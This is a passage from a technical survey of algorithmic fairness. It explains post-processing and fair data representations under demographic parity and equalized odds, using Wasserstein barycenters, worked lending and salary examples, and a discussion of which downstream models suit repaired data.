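The theory behind the two steps makes the demanding assumption that the unadjusted prediction captures everything the features and group reveal about the outcome. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, point out that squared loss doesn't need this assumption, because only the conditional mean affects which prediction is best. Pinball loss does need it. Two applicants may have the same 75th percentile but very different salary ranges, so raising both predictions by $5,000 changes their expected losses by different amounts. Ranking applicants by percentile alone hides this difference. Yes-or-no outcomes avoid the problem, since the probability of "yes" describes the whole distribution.

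### Model dependence

Xu and Strohmer also call post-processing model-dependent, and this criticism is stronger. The theorem optimises over all functions of X and Z, but a practitioner fits a model g from a restricted class, such as linear functions. Post-processing then finds the fair predictor closest to g, which may not be the one closest to E(Y|X,Z).

For any predictor f,

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − g)²] + E[(g − f)²] + 2E[(Y − g)(g − f)].

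The last term is zero when g is the conditional expectation. For other models it is generally nonzero and depends on f, so the fair predictor closest to g may not be the most accurate fair predictor.

Suppose there are two equally large groups, each with a lower and an upper half. The true average outcomes are 30 and 70 in group A, and 40 and 60 in group B. A model predicts 40 and 60 in both groups, perhaps because a penalty on large coefficients has narrowed the gap between its predictions for group A. These predictions already satisfy parity, so the rank formula does not change them. They add 10² = 100 to the squared error in group A and nothing in group B, or 50 on average, while the best fair predictions, 35 and 65, would add 25.

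The model in this example is miscalibrated because members of group A who receive a prediction of 40 have an average outcome of 30. If a model is calibrated within each group, the extra term is zero for every f that uses only g and Z. The barycenter rule then gives the most accurate fair predictor that uses only the model's output and the person's group. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2023) prove the corresponding result for classifiers in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, and suggest recalibrating the model on labelled data before adjusting it. In the example, recalibration would change group A's predictions to 30 and 70, and the rank formula would then give 35 and 65.

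Recalibration cannot restore information that the model never used, such as a useful feature that a linear model ignores. The problem shrinks as the base model approaches the conditional expectation, and Fukuchi's optimality result for post-processing assumes a base method that learns as fast as possible. The problem remains for practitioners who deliberately choose a simple model or have little data.

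### Adjusting the decisions of a classifier

A classifier's final output is a decision, such as approving or rejecting a loan, and it is usually judged by the share of its decisions that are correct. Approving a borrower who will repay with probability m is correct with probability m, and rejecting that borrower is correct with probability 1 − m. Approving rather than rejecting therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2m − 1.

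When statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups, the lender makes the most correct decisions by approving the borrowers most likely to repay in each group, using a separate cut-off for each. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) shows that group-specific cut-offs remain optimal when the lender only has to keep the gap in approval rates below a limit. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends this result to several other measures of disparity. If many borrowers have the same score, the lender may have to approve some of them at random to match the rates.

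Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, developed post-processing for a goal other than parity, which they argue can rule out even a perfect predictor. Their goal, equalized odds, requires that borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that borrowers who would default also have the same chance in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay.

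Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group B. The lender sees only the model's decision and the borrower's group, so its options are to keep or reverse decisions with chosen probabilities. Hardt and colleagues show that the best probabilities solve a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If half of each group would repay and both kinds of error cost the same, the solution leaves group B alone and reverses a random sixth of the decisions in group A. The approval rates in group A become

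- repayers: 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7;
- defaulters: 0.2 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.3.

Both groups now have the same rates, but group A's error has risen from 20% to 30% and nobody in group B is better off. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports that researchers have found such randomisation discouraging. A lender with access to scores can also set a different cut-off for each group. Equal opportunity then needs no randomisation, although equalized odds still may. Setting up the adjustment for either criterion requires data on who repaid in the past, while parity requires only scores and group membership.

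Some fairness criteria need more than cut-offs. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies a rule under which approved borrowers must be equally likely to repay in both groups, as must rejected borrowers. On data about FICO scores, a US measure of creditworthiness, the most accurate classifier was right in 88.2% of cases, but 91% of the white borrowers it approved repaid, compared with 79% of the black borrowers. The best classifier that met the rule was right in 86.8% of cases, and no cut-off could produce its decisions for white borrowers.

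### When correcting a trained classifier fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that the correction by Hardt and colleagues can be far from optimal. In their example, X, Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and half of all outcomes are 1. In one version, Z equals Y in 95% of cases and X equals Y in 90%, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent.

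A classifier that minimises its error rate predicts Z and ignores X, because Z is slightly more reliable. Everyone in a group then gets the same label, so the only corrections that satisfy equalized odds ignore the data altogether and are wrong half the time. Yet predicting X satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of only 10%.

The failure comes from correcting labels instead of probabilities. In the same example, the probability that Y = 1 is

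| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| Z = 1 | 0.68 | 0.994 |

A cut-off of 0.1 for Z = 0 and 0.9 for Z = 1 recovers X exactly. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting the true probabilities gives the best classifier under equalized odds. Woodworth and colleagues add that this also works for a model trained to minimise any strictly convex loss, as long as the model can represent every function of X and Z. Error rate and hinge loss, which support vector machines use, are not strictly convex, and the correction fails for both in the example.

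Post-processing a restricted model can fail even if the model was trained with squared loss. If the model may use only one input, it picks Z, and correcting it for equalized odds again yields a constant, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that used X alone would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.09. Calibration doesn't prevent this failure, because the model that uses Z is already calibrated within each group. An explicit squared-loss objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good post-processing.

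The damage depends on the fairness criterion. Under statistical parity, the best correction of the labels in this example still has an error of 50%, compared with about 45.6% for the best possible fair classifier. The outcome nearly coincides with group membership, so parity itself removes most of the accuracy, and a poor starting model can reduce it only slightly further. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training must take fairness into account. The example supports this for models that output only labels or can use few inputs, but much less for flexible models that estimate probabilities.

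### Fair classification as fair regression with a cut-off

Le Gouic and colleagues noted that their theorem gives only a bound for yes-or-no predictions, because the best unadjusted regression predicts probabilities and a classifier cannot. *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) later showed exactly how classification relates to regression under statistical parity. When the classifier may use Z, the most accurate fair classifier predicts "yes" whenever the optimal fair regression predicts at least 1/2.

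A short calculation shows why. The best fair classifier approves the same top share of every group. Compared with rejecting everyone, approving the people at percentile u changes the expected share of correct decisions among them by

Σ p_z (2Q_z(u) − 1) = 2 Σ p_z Q_z(u) − 1.

The sum on the right is the barycenter prediction at percentile u. The lender should approve exactly the percentiles where this prediction exceeds 1/2. The proof assumes that each group's probabilities have a continuous distribution without gaps.

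Gaucher and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally large groups and one feature, x. The feature is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is −1 in the first group and 1 in the second. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) in both groups. They fit a logistic regression and pass its output through the algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues before applying the cut-off. If the probabilities are known exactly, the unadjusted classifier approves 16% of the first group and 84% of the second. The median member has a probability of 0.27 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. These average to 1/2, so the fair classifier approves the top half of each group. Accuracy falls from about 73.5% to 64.7%.

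This is a counterexample to Xu and Strohmer's claim. The model is trained with cross-entropy and evaluated by its error rate, yet the squared-distance barycenter leads to the best fair classifier.

Gaucher and colleagues also show that the loss of accuracy is at most the square root of the mean squared error that parity adds in regression. In the example, the bound is 20 percentage points and the actual loss is 8.8, so the added regression error is only a rough guide to the loss of accuracy.

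The result extends to other measures of classification performance, such as the F-score, which is twice the number of correct approvals divided by the number of approvals plus the number of actual positives. The F-score suits problems where finding positives matters more than correctly rejecting negatives. The fair regression stays the same and only the cut-off changes. In the example, the best cut-off for the F-score is about 0.35, which approves 79% of each group instead of 50%.

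A lender can therefore compute the fair scores once and choose the cut-off later. Gaucher and colleagues show that this does not reduce accuracy, because the most accurate classifier with parity of decisions comes from applying a cut-off to scores that also satisfy parity.

All this assumes access to Z. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) finds that without Z, the best fair classifier relies on the probability that a person belongs to each group, given the person's features.

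### Wasserstein-1 distance and several classes

An earlier method for classifiers, published by Jiang and colleagues in 2020, also moves each group's scores to a barycenter, but measures distance by Wasserstein-1, the average absolute movement. Le Gouic and colleagues describe this barycenter as minimising an upper bound on the classification error. Gaucher and colleagues point out that it may not be unique. If two equally large groups have scores of 0.3 and 0.7 at some rank, moving both to any value in between requires the same total movement, while the total squared movement is smallest at 0.5.

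With two groups of unequal size, the Wasserstein-1 barycenter is the larger group's distribution, because the weighted median of two values is the one with more weight. Only the smaller group's scores are adjusted. This changes few scores, but it can reduce accuracy. Suppose 60% of borrowers belong to a group with a score of 0.52 at some rank, and the other 40% to a group with a score of 0.30. If the lender applies a cut-off of 1/2 to the larger group's scores, it approves everyone at that rank, and 43.2% of these decisions are correct. The squared-distance barycenter gives everyone at that rank a score of 0.432, so the lender rejects them and is right 56.8% of the time.

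Wasserstein-1 distance has a more exact role when there are more than two classes. Xian and colleagues represent each person by a list of class probabilities, and each possible decision by a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. For someone with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, choosing the first class gives the list 1, 0 and 0. The absolute differences between the two lists add up to 1, and half of that, 0.5, is the chance that the choice is wrong. Moving probabilities to decisions over the smallest total distance therefore minimises the error rate.

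Parity requires every class to receive the same share of each group. Xian and colleagues solve a single linear program to find both the best shares and the best way to assign people to classes. When several people have the same probabilities, the solution may divide them among classes at random. The barycenter here contains only final decisions, whereas the one in Jiang's method contains scores that still need a cut-off.

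The optimal classifier under parity can assign people to a class that is nobody's most likely one. Suppose there are two equally large groups and three classes. Everyone in the first group has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three classes, and everyone in the second has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Without parity, the optimal classifier assigns the first group to the first class and the second group to the third, with an error of 50%. Under parity, it assigns everyone to the second class, with an error of 60%. Assigning everyone to the first class or everyone to the third would give an average error of 70%.

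As in regression, parity holds for any base model if the groups' score distributions are known, while accuracy depends on the model's quality. Xian and colleagues prove that the error rate exceeds the fair optimum by at most the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities, summed over the classes. They found only one earlier post-processing method that handles several groups and several classes at once, by Alghamdi and colleagues. In Xian and colleagues' experiments, it did worse than their own method, especially with many groups and classes.

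## How a fair representation is built

A fair representation is a corrected version of the training data, made before anyone chooses a model. Researchers had repaired data in several ways before Xu and Strohmer, but mostly for yes-or-no classification, and they had no general account of how much accuracy models trained on the repaired data could keep.

### Earlier methods of data repair

Some early repairs changed only the recorded outcomes. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method by Kamiran and Calders called massaging. It trains a classifier on the original records and ranks the rejected members of the disadvantaged group by their predicted chance of a positive label. It then relabels the highest-ranked members as positive until both groups have the same share of positives. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in the records got a job, the method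 relabels the 20 rejected women with the highest predicted chance. As with reweighing, the unchanged features can still lead to unequal predictions.

Zemel and colleagues kept the labels and replaced the features. Their method places a small number of prototypes among the data points and gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with higher probabilities for closer prototypes. Training adjusts the prototypes to keep three quantities small: the difference between the groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the original features, and the error in predicting a yes-or-no label. An impartial party could build this representation and pass it to vendors, who would train their own classifiers on it.

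This method is designed to equalize the groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. Suppose every woman belongs to each of two prototypes with probability 0.5, while half the men belong entirely to one prototype and half to the other. The averages are equal, but if the prototypes have scores of 0 and 1, every woman scores 0.5 and every man scores 0 or 1. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) also wanted a representation that third parties could use for purposes unknown in advance. They used adversarial training, in which one network builds the representation while another is trained to recover sensitive information from it.

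*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) presents a rank-based repair that also leaves the class labels unchanged. For each feature, the method finds a person's rank within their group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. This resembles the rank formula for post-processing, but uses a median instead of the weighted average. After the repair, each feature has the same distribution in every group, but the joint distribution of several features can still differ between groups.

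Suppose education and experience scores are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both women and men, but their correlation is 0.6 among women and −0.6 among men. Repairing one feature at a time changes nothing, because each already has the same distribution in both groups. Yet the sum of the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.79 among women and 0.89 among men, so a model that adds them violates parity.

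*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) extends the repair to whole lists of features, for use in binary classification. It matches the records of two groups so that matched records are as close as possible overall, then moves each record part of the way towards its match. Both groups end up with the same distribution, called their barycenter, which lies between the original two. When the groups differ in size, one record may have several matches. For example, if one group has values of 0 and 10 and the other has a single value of 4, the midpoints are 2 and 7. Replacing the 4 with two half-weight records at 2 and 7 makes the groups identical, whereas replacing it with the average of the midpoints, 4.5, would leave them different. The paper proves that splitting records in this way achieves full parity on the sample. The matching covers only people in the sample, so *A proposal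 of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) fits a smooth map through the matched points to repair the features of new people.

*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) changes features and outcomes together. The method replaces each record with a randomly drawn one and chooses the replacement probabilities by convex optimisation, which computers can solve reliably. The new data must stay as close as possible to the original distribution, subject to two limits. The first keeps each group's rate of positive outcomes within a set percentage of a target. With a target of 40% and a tolerance of 5%, each group's rate must lie between 38% and 42%. The second limits the expected change to each record, which can prevent the method from turning a very low credit score into a very high one. Without this limit,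 the method could replace everyone with a random draw from the whole population, which would satisfy parity and preserve the overall distribution but discard everything known about each person.

Calmon and colleagues' method requires discrete features and a yes-or-no outcome. It controls the repaired outcomes rather than the repaired features, so a model trained on the repaired data achieves parity only if it estimates the probabilities of those outcomes well. Xu and Strohmer wanted a repair that would also cover regression and several outcomes, and that would guarantee parity through the features.

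### The optimisation problem

Xu and Strohmer repair features and outcomes with separate maps, and each group has its own pair:

X~ = T_x(X,Z) and Y~ = T_y(Y,Z).

They look for the maps that minimise

E[(Y − E(Y~|X~))²]

on the condition that X~ and E(Y~|X~,Z) are each independent of Z. If there are several outcomes, the square stands for the sum of the squared errors.

The error compares predictions with the original outcome Y, even though the model learns from Y~. If the comparison used Y~, a repair that set every outcome to the same number would have no error.

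The objective involves the conditional expectation rather than a particular model. To justify this, Xu and Strohmer split the error of a downstream model f. Writing RMSE for the root of the mean squared difference between two quantities, the triangle inequality gives

RMSE(Y, f(X~)) ≤ RMSE(Y, E(Y~|X~)) + RMSE(E(Y~|X~), f(X~)).

The first term on the right depends only on the repaired data, so the person who repairs the data minimises it. The second measures how well the model learns from those data, and whoever trains the model can reduce it by choosing and tuning the model. The sum is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

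### Why the outcomes change too

If X~ has the same distribution in every group, so does every function of X~. Any model that uses only the repaired features therefore satisfies parity, even if it was trained on the original outcomes and predicts them badly.

Repairing the outcomes matters when a model can also use Z. Xu and Strohmer give the extreme example Y = kZ, in which group membership alone determines the outcome. Suppose Z is 0 for women and 1 for men, and k is 10. A model with access to Z predicts 0 for every woman and 10 for every man, however thoroughly the features are repaired. The condition on E(Y~|X~,Z) rules this out. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate repair moves both outcomes to 5, and Z no longer helps to predict them.

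Xu and Strohmer apply their independence condition to the perfect predictor. Requiring the model's own predictions to be independent of Z would make the repair depend on the model. As a model that uses Z gets closer to the perfect predictor, its predictions get closer to parity, so training for accuracy also improves fairness.

They also discuss a stronger condition and a weaker one, which requires only that X~ be independent of Z and leaves the outcomes unchanged. They say the weaker condition gives more accuracy but less protection. For a given X~, repairing the outcomes cannot make a model without Z more accurate, because E(Y|X~) is already the most accurate prediction of Y from X~. Someone who is sure that downstream models will never be given Z therefore has little reason to change the outcomes.

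The stronger condition requires the pair (X~, Y~) to be independent of Z. This makes the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average, equal across groups at every value of X~. Xu and Strohmer recommend it for data publishers who don't know which column users will want to predict, and accept a greater loss of accuracy. They satisfy it by treating the outcomes as further features and repairing all the columns together. The resulting map generally mixes the columns, so an applicant's repaired education score could depend on a salary that isn't yet known. The stronger repair is therefore better suited to releasing complete records than to predicting new outcomes.

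Other fairness goals require different conditions. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) makes features independent of the sensitive attribute only among people who share another attribute. An employer could use this to compare women and men within the same occupation while preserving differences between occupations. *Fairness in Machine Learning via Optimal Transport* (Xu, 2024) uses barycenters within levels of another variable to build representations for equalized odds.

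### Three steps from raw to repaired data

The objective splits into three parts:

E[(Y − E(Y~|X~))²] = E[(Y − E(Y|X,Z))²] + E[(E(Y|X,Z) − E(Y|X~,Z))²] + E[(E(Y|X~,Z) − E(Y~|X~))²].

The first part is the usual unavoidable error, which no repair can reduce. The second part is the information lost when X~ replaces X. It is zero if each group's feature map is reversible, since anyone who knows X~ and Z can then recover X. The transport maps to the barycenter are reversible when the features have a density in each group. Other reversible maps to a common distribution would also make this part zero. Xu and Strohmer choose the barycenter for theoretical and computational convenience.

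The third part is the cost of parity. If it reaches its minimum, E(Y~|X~) is the barycenter of the groups' conditional expectations, just as in post-processing. A fair representation can't do better than that, because E(Y~|X~) is itself a fair predictor and the barycenter theorem covers all fair predictors. The aim of the construction is to reach the same minimum in three steps:

1. Move each group's features to the barycenter of the groups' feature distributions. The result is X~.
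2. For each group, find the transport map from the distribution of E(Y|X~,Z) to the barycenter of these distributions.
3. Apply that group's map to its recorded outcomes. The result is Y~. Then pool the records of all groups into one training set.

The third step can apply a map derived from averages to individual outcomes because the map is affine, so mapping the outcomes and then averaging them gives the same result as mapping their average. Suppose two people with the same features earn 40 and 60 thousand dollars, an average of 50. The affine map 1.5y − 10 turns their salaries into 50 and 80, which average 65, and it also turns 50 into 65. A curved map lacks this property. For example, y²/50 turns the salaries into 32 and 72, which average 52, but leaves 50 unchanged.

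For any affine map T_z, with Y as a single outcome or a list,

E(T_z(Y)|X~, Z = z) = T_z(E(Y|X~, Z = z)).

Applying the map to each outcome and then averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging first. Xu and Strohmer use this property to correct the training data instead of the predictions. The feature map doesn't need this property, because the first step only has to give the features a common distribution. Xu and Strohmer therefore suggest more flexible feature maps for images and other data with a complex structure.

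### The running example

In the earlier example, groups A and B are equally large. X is normal in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group A and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in group B. E(Y|X,Z) is X in group A and X + 1 in group B.

The barycenter of the features is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5. The feature maps are

- group A: X~ = 1 + 1.5x;
- group B: X~ = 1 + 0.75(x − 2).

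Over both groups together, the variance of the feature falls from 3.5 to 2.25. The lost variance came from the differences between the groups.

Expressed in terms of X~, the conditional expectations of the original outcome are

- group A: (2/3)(X~ − 1);
- group B: 3 + (4/3)(X~ − 1).

These averages have the same distributions as the unadjusted predictions in the post-processing example, so the maps to the barycenter are the same too. This time, however, they act on recorded outcomes:

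- group A: Y~ = 1.5 + 1.5y;
- group B: Y~ = 1.5 + 0.75(y − 3).

The table follows four people whose features are one standard deviation above their group's mean.

| Group | x | y | X~ | Y~ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

All four now have the same feature value. The original outcomes average 1 in group A and 5 in group B, while the repaired outcomes average 3 in both. In general, substituting the conditional expectations into the outcome maps gives, in both groups,

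E(Y~|X~) = X~ + 0.5.

In terms of the original feature, this prediction is 1.5 + 1.5x in group A and 1.5 + 0.75(x − 2) in group B. These are the same as the earlier post-processed predictions.

In this example, repairing the outcomes changes the predictions only if the model uses Z. A model that trains on X~ and the original outcomes, without Z, learns the average of the two groups' conditional expectations, which is X~ + 0.5, the same as it would learn from the repaired outcomes. A model that also uses Z would predict 1 and 5 for the people in the table if it trained on the original outcomes, but 3 for everyone if it trained on the repaired ones.

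The spread of the repaired outcomes still differs between groups. In group A, one person's outcome is 1.5 above the group's average and the other's is 1.5 below it, while in group B the distances are 0.75. The condition on E(Y~|X~,Z) permits this difference, but the stronger condition on the pair (X~, Y~) does not.

### The affine map for several features

With a single feature, the affine map subtracts the group's mean, rescales the result to the barycenter's standard deviation and adds the overall mean. With several features, covariance matrices take the place of variances. Let m_z and S_z be the mean and covariance matrix of the features in group z, m the overall mean and S the covariance matrix of the barycenter. The map is

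x~ = m + T_z(x − m_z), where T_z = S_z^(−1/2) (S_z^(1/2) S S_z^(1/2))^(1/2) S_z^(−1/2).

The power 1/2 denotes the matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself, and −1/2 denotes the inverse of that square root. Multiplying out the formula gives T_z S_z T_z = S, so the repaired features have the same covariance matrix in every group. Of all the matrices that achieve this, T_z makes the smallest average squared change to the features.

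The formula requires S, which solves the equation

S = Σ p_z (S^(1/2) S_z S^(1/2))^(1/2).

Since S appears on both sides of the equation, Xu and Strohmer find it by fixed-point iteration. They insert a guess on the right, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. In the running example, a starting variance of 1 leads to 1.5, 1.84, 2.03 and 2.14, and further steps approach the correct value, 2.25.

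The matrix removes the correlation between the education and experience scores, which is 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Repairing one feature at a time would leave this difference in place. If women and men are equally numerous, each score has a variance of 0.9 in the barycenter, and the two scores are uncorrelated. For women, the repaired education score is 1.125 times education minus 0.375 times experience. For men, it is 1.125 times education plus 0.375 times experience. The repaired experience score uses the same formulas with education and experience swapped. After the repair, the sum of the two scores has the same distribution among women and men.

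The repaired columns lose some of their plain meaning. A woman's repaired education score depends partly on her experience, which may make a downstream model harder to explain. The inverse in the formula also exists only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others in any group. A practitioner who codes occupation as a full set of yes-or-no columns must first drop one of them, because the columns always add up to 1.

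### The two algorithms

Xu and Strohmer's algorithm for the features uses only means and covariances:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the features in each group.
2. Repeat the fixed-point iteration until S changes by less than a chosen tolerance.
3. Compute T_z for each group and apply the affine map to that group's features.
4. If a column must stay yes-or-no, turn each repaired value into a probability and draw 0 or 1 at random.

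The practitioner keeps the means and matrices and uses them to repair the features of new people. New people need no outcome map, because the downstream model predicts directly on the repaired scale.

The algorithm for the outcomes has the same structure but starts from a different covariance matrix. It needs the covariance of the conditional expectation E(Y|X~,Z), which nobody observes directly. Let C_z be the matrix of covariances between the outcomes and the repaired features in group z, and let S be the covariance matrix of the repaired features. The algorithm uses

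C_z S^(−1) C_zᵀ,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. This is the covariance matrix of the predictions that a linear regression of Y on X~ would give within the group. In the running example, the covariance between outcome and repaired feature is 1.5 in group A and 3 in group B. The formula gives 1.5²/2.25 = 1 and 3²/2.25 = 4, which are the correct variances.

Using the variance of the outcomes would give the wrong maps, because it includes the scatter around the conditional expectation. If that scatter has a variance of 1 in both groups, the outcomes have variances of 2 and 5. Equalising those variances would multiply the outcomes by about 1.29 in group A and 0.82 in group B, instead of 1.5 and 0.75. The conditional expectations would then have standard deviations of 1.29 and 1.63, and a model with access to Z could still produce unequal predictions.

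This scheme works less well for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men in the records got a job, the groups are the same size, and the outcome maps only shift the values. The shift raises women's outcomes from 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 1.1, and lowers men's to −0.1 and 0.9. Both groups now average 0.5, but 1.1 and −0.1 cannot be probabilities. If the practitioner cuts them off at 1 and 0 before drawing labels, the expected hiring rates are 46% for women and 54% for men, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.

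### Normal data and the general case

Suppose features and outcomes are jointly normal within each group, with invertible covariance matrices. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so matching these across groups makes X~ fully independent of Z. The conditional expectation is then linear in X~ and also normal, so the outcome maps make E(Y~|X~,Z) independent of Z as well, and both fairness conditions hold exactly.

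Xu and Strohmer also state that the repaired pair is optimal for normal data. Their proof assumes that the groups' repaired averages agree at every value of X~, but the construction only ensures that they have the same distribution. The averages agree in the running example because there is one feature and the expected outcome rises with it in both groups. If the expected outcome fell as the feature rose in one group, the pooled data would mix opposite trends and predictions would be less accurate.

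For other data, affine maps generally cannot give the groups the same distribution, because shifting and rescaling do not change a distribution's shape. The features can still be made fully independent of group membership if the groups' feature distributions are shifted and rescaled versions of one another. Otherwise, Xu and Strohmer require only that the means and covariances of X~ and of E(Y~|X~,Z) be equal across groups. They point out that methods that use only means and covariances, such as principal component analysis, then cannot recover group membership. This does not guarantee parity for a downstream model that responds to other differences between the groups' distributions.

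Even the relaxed result rests on two assumptions. One is that the regression formula gives the true covariance of the conditional expectation, which holds when expected outcomes are linear in the repaired features within each group. If salaries rise with experience and later fall, a straight-line fit may show almost no relationship, and the algorithm will rescale the outcomes by the wrong amount. Xu and Strohmer keep the formula in such cases as the best affine estimate available before training.

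The other assumption, about the choice of features, is that for any alternative repair with equal means and covariances, either the alternative or X~ contains all the information in the other. This is a demanding condition, because two repairs can easily each retain something the other loses. To support their choice, Xu and Strohmer prove that X~ has the largest total variance of any such repair. However, variance is only a rough proxy for information, since a feature can vary a lot without helping to predict the outcome.

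## Which models can be trained on a fair representation

A fair representation guarantees parity for every model that uses only the repaired features X~. Its accuracy guarantee covers models that estimate the conditional expectation of the repaired outcomes. Xu and Strohmer offer their repaired data for any model that estimates this expectation. That condition is stricter than parity requires, unless the model also uses Z.

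### Parity for any model that uses only X~

If X~ is independent of Z, any function of X~ satisfies parity, whatever its loss or training method, so the model can be a neural network, a support vector machine or a handwritten scoring rule. Decisions based on its scores also satisfy parity, as long as the cut-off is the same for everyone. But the guarantee applies to new people, not to the training records. For example, a model that copies the outcome of the closest training record will return each training record's own outcome, and so reproduce any gap between the groups in those records.

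Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, give a version for imperfect repairs. They measure dependence by the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the largest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the sensitive attribute Z. It ranges from 0, when the two are independent, to 1. Any function of a model's predictions is also a function of the features, so the predictions cannot depend on Z more strongly than the features do.

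For two groups of equal size, this limits the KS distance. Let r be the overall share of people with predictions at or below t, and let g be the gap between the groups' shares. The correlation between group membership and having such a prediction is g/(2√(r(1 − r))). Since √(r(1 − r)) is at most 1/2, g is at most the correlation. If a repair leaves a maximal correlation of 0.1, no model that uses only X~ can have a KS distance above 0.1 or a gap in approval rates above 10 percentage points. The maximal correlation is hard to estimate because it is a maximum over all functions of the features.

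Sohn and colleagues use the same result to criticise repairs that aim at full independence. Only the predictions need to be fair, so making all the features independent of Z may destroy useful information. In their method, the person who repairs the data also trains a model on them and penalises dependence between its predictions and Z. They then derive conditions under which models that other people train on the repaired data also make fair predictions. In a toy example with random forests, support vector regression and nearest neighbours, their method gave a better balance of squared error and group differences than repairs of the whole feature distribution. But someone who publishes data for unknown users cannot check those conditions for each user's model, and would not need to if the features were fully independent of Z.

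Changing the records also works with models that cannot use reweighing. Standard nearest-neighbour methods have no natural way to use weights, as Sohn and colleagues point out, but they can use repaired features like any others.

### The error inequality

Write q for E(Y~|X~), the prediction of a perfect downstream model. The error bound on which Xu and Strohmer base their construction adds two terms: RMSE(Y, q), which is the same for every model, and RMSE(q, f(X~)), the model's own error. It follows from expanding the squared error of a model f:

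E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − q)²] + E[(q − f)²] + 2E[(Y − q)(q − f)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last product term is at most 2 × RMSE(Y, q) × RMSE(q, f(X~)), so the right-hand side is at most (RMSE(Y, q) + RMSE(q, f(X~)))².

Practitioners can reduce the second term, even though nobody observes q, by choosing the model with the lowest mean squared error on repaired test records. That model is the closest to q, by the usual decomposition of squared error.

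In the running example, parity adds 2.5 to the mean squared error. If outcomes also scatter around their conditional expectation with a variance of 1, the first term is √3.5, or 1.87. For a model whose own error is 0.5, the inequality gives an upper bound of 2.37 on the total. The actual total is 1.94, the square root of 3.5 + 0.25, because the average original outcome at each value of X~ equals q here, which makes the product term zero. In other cases the product term may not be zero, and a smaller second term lowers the upper bound but not necessarily the error.

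A model's error on repaired outcomes can differ greatly from its error on the original outcomes. The same model has a mean squared error of 1.66 against the repaired outcomes and 3.75 against the original ones. An employer who takes the first figure as the expected error on real salaries will underestimate that error by more than half.

### Losses that aim at the conditional expectation

A model's own error can approach zero only if its training aims at q. Squared loss does this, and so does a whole family called Bregman losses. Each member comes from a convex function φ:

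D(y,q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

Let m be the average of y. Replacing the prediction m with some other prediction q raises the average loss by

φ(m) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(m − q) = D(m,q).

This is never negative, because a convex curve lies above its tangents. The average m is therefore always an optimal prediction. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared loss, φ(y) = y log y gives the usual loss for counts, and φ(y) = y log y + (1 − y) log(1 − y) gives logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for yes-or-no outcomes. Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved in 2005 that, under mild conditions, only losses in this family have the average as their best prediction for every distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians call a loss proper if the true probability minimises it on average.

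The loss only sets the target. Whether a model reaches it depends on what the model can represent and on the amount of data.

| Model | What it estimates | When its own error can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Conditional expectation | q is linear in X~ |
| Logistic regression | Class probability | The log-odds of q are linear in X~ |
| Neural network with squared or logistic loss | Conditional expectation | The network is large enough, data are plentiful and training succeeds |
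| Random forest | Average outcome in the leaves | Leaves cover ever smaller regions while predictions average over many records |
| Nearest neighbours | Average outcome of the k closest records | k grows with the data, but more slowly than the number of records |
| Regression with absolute loss | Median | The median equals the average |
| Support vector machine with hinge loss | The likelier class | Not in general |

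Nearest-neighbour models can be trained on a fair representation even though they minimise no loss. In the running example, repaired outcomes scatter around q with an average variance of 1.41. A prediction from one neighbour keeps all of this variance, while averaging over 25 neighbours reduces it to 1.41/25, or about 0.06. With too many neighbours, the average includes people whose features are too different from those of the person being predicted.

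Repairing the data may change how well a simple model fits. If expected outcomes are linear in the features within each group, they remain linear after an affine repair, and their average across groups is also linear. But the average of two logistic curves with different centres isn't a logistic curve, so logistic regression may fit the pooled data less well than it fitted each group.

### Support vector machines

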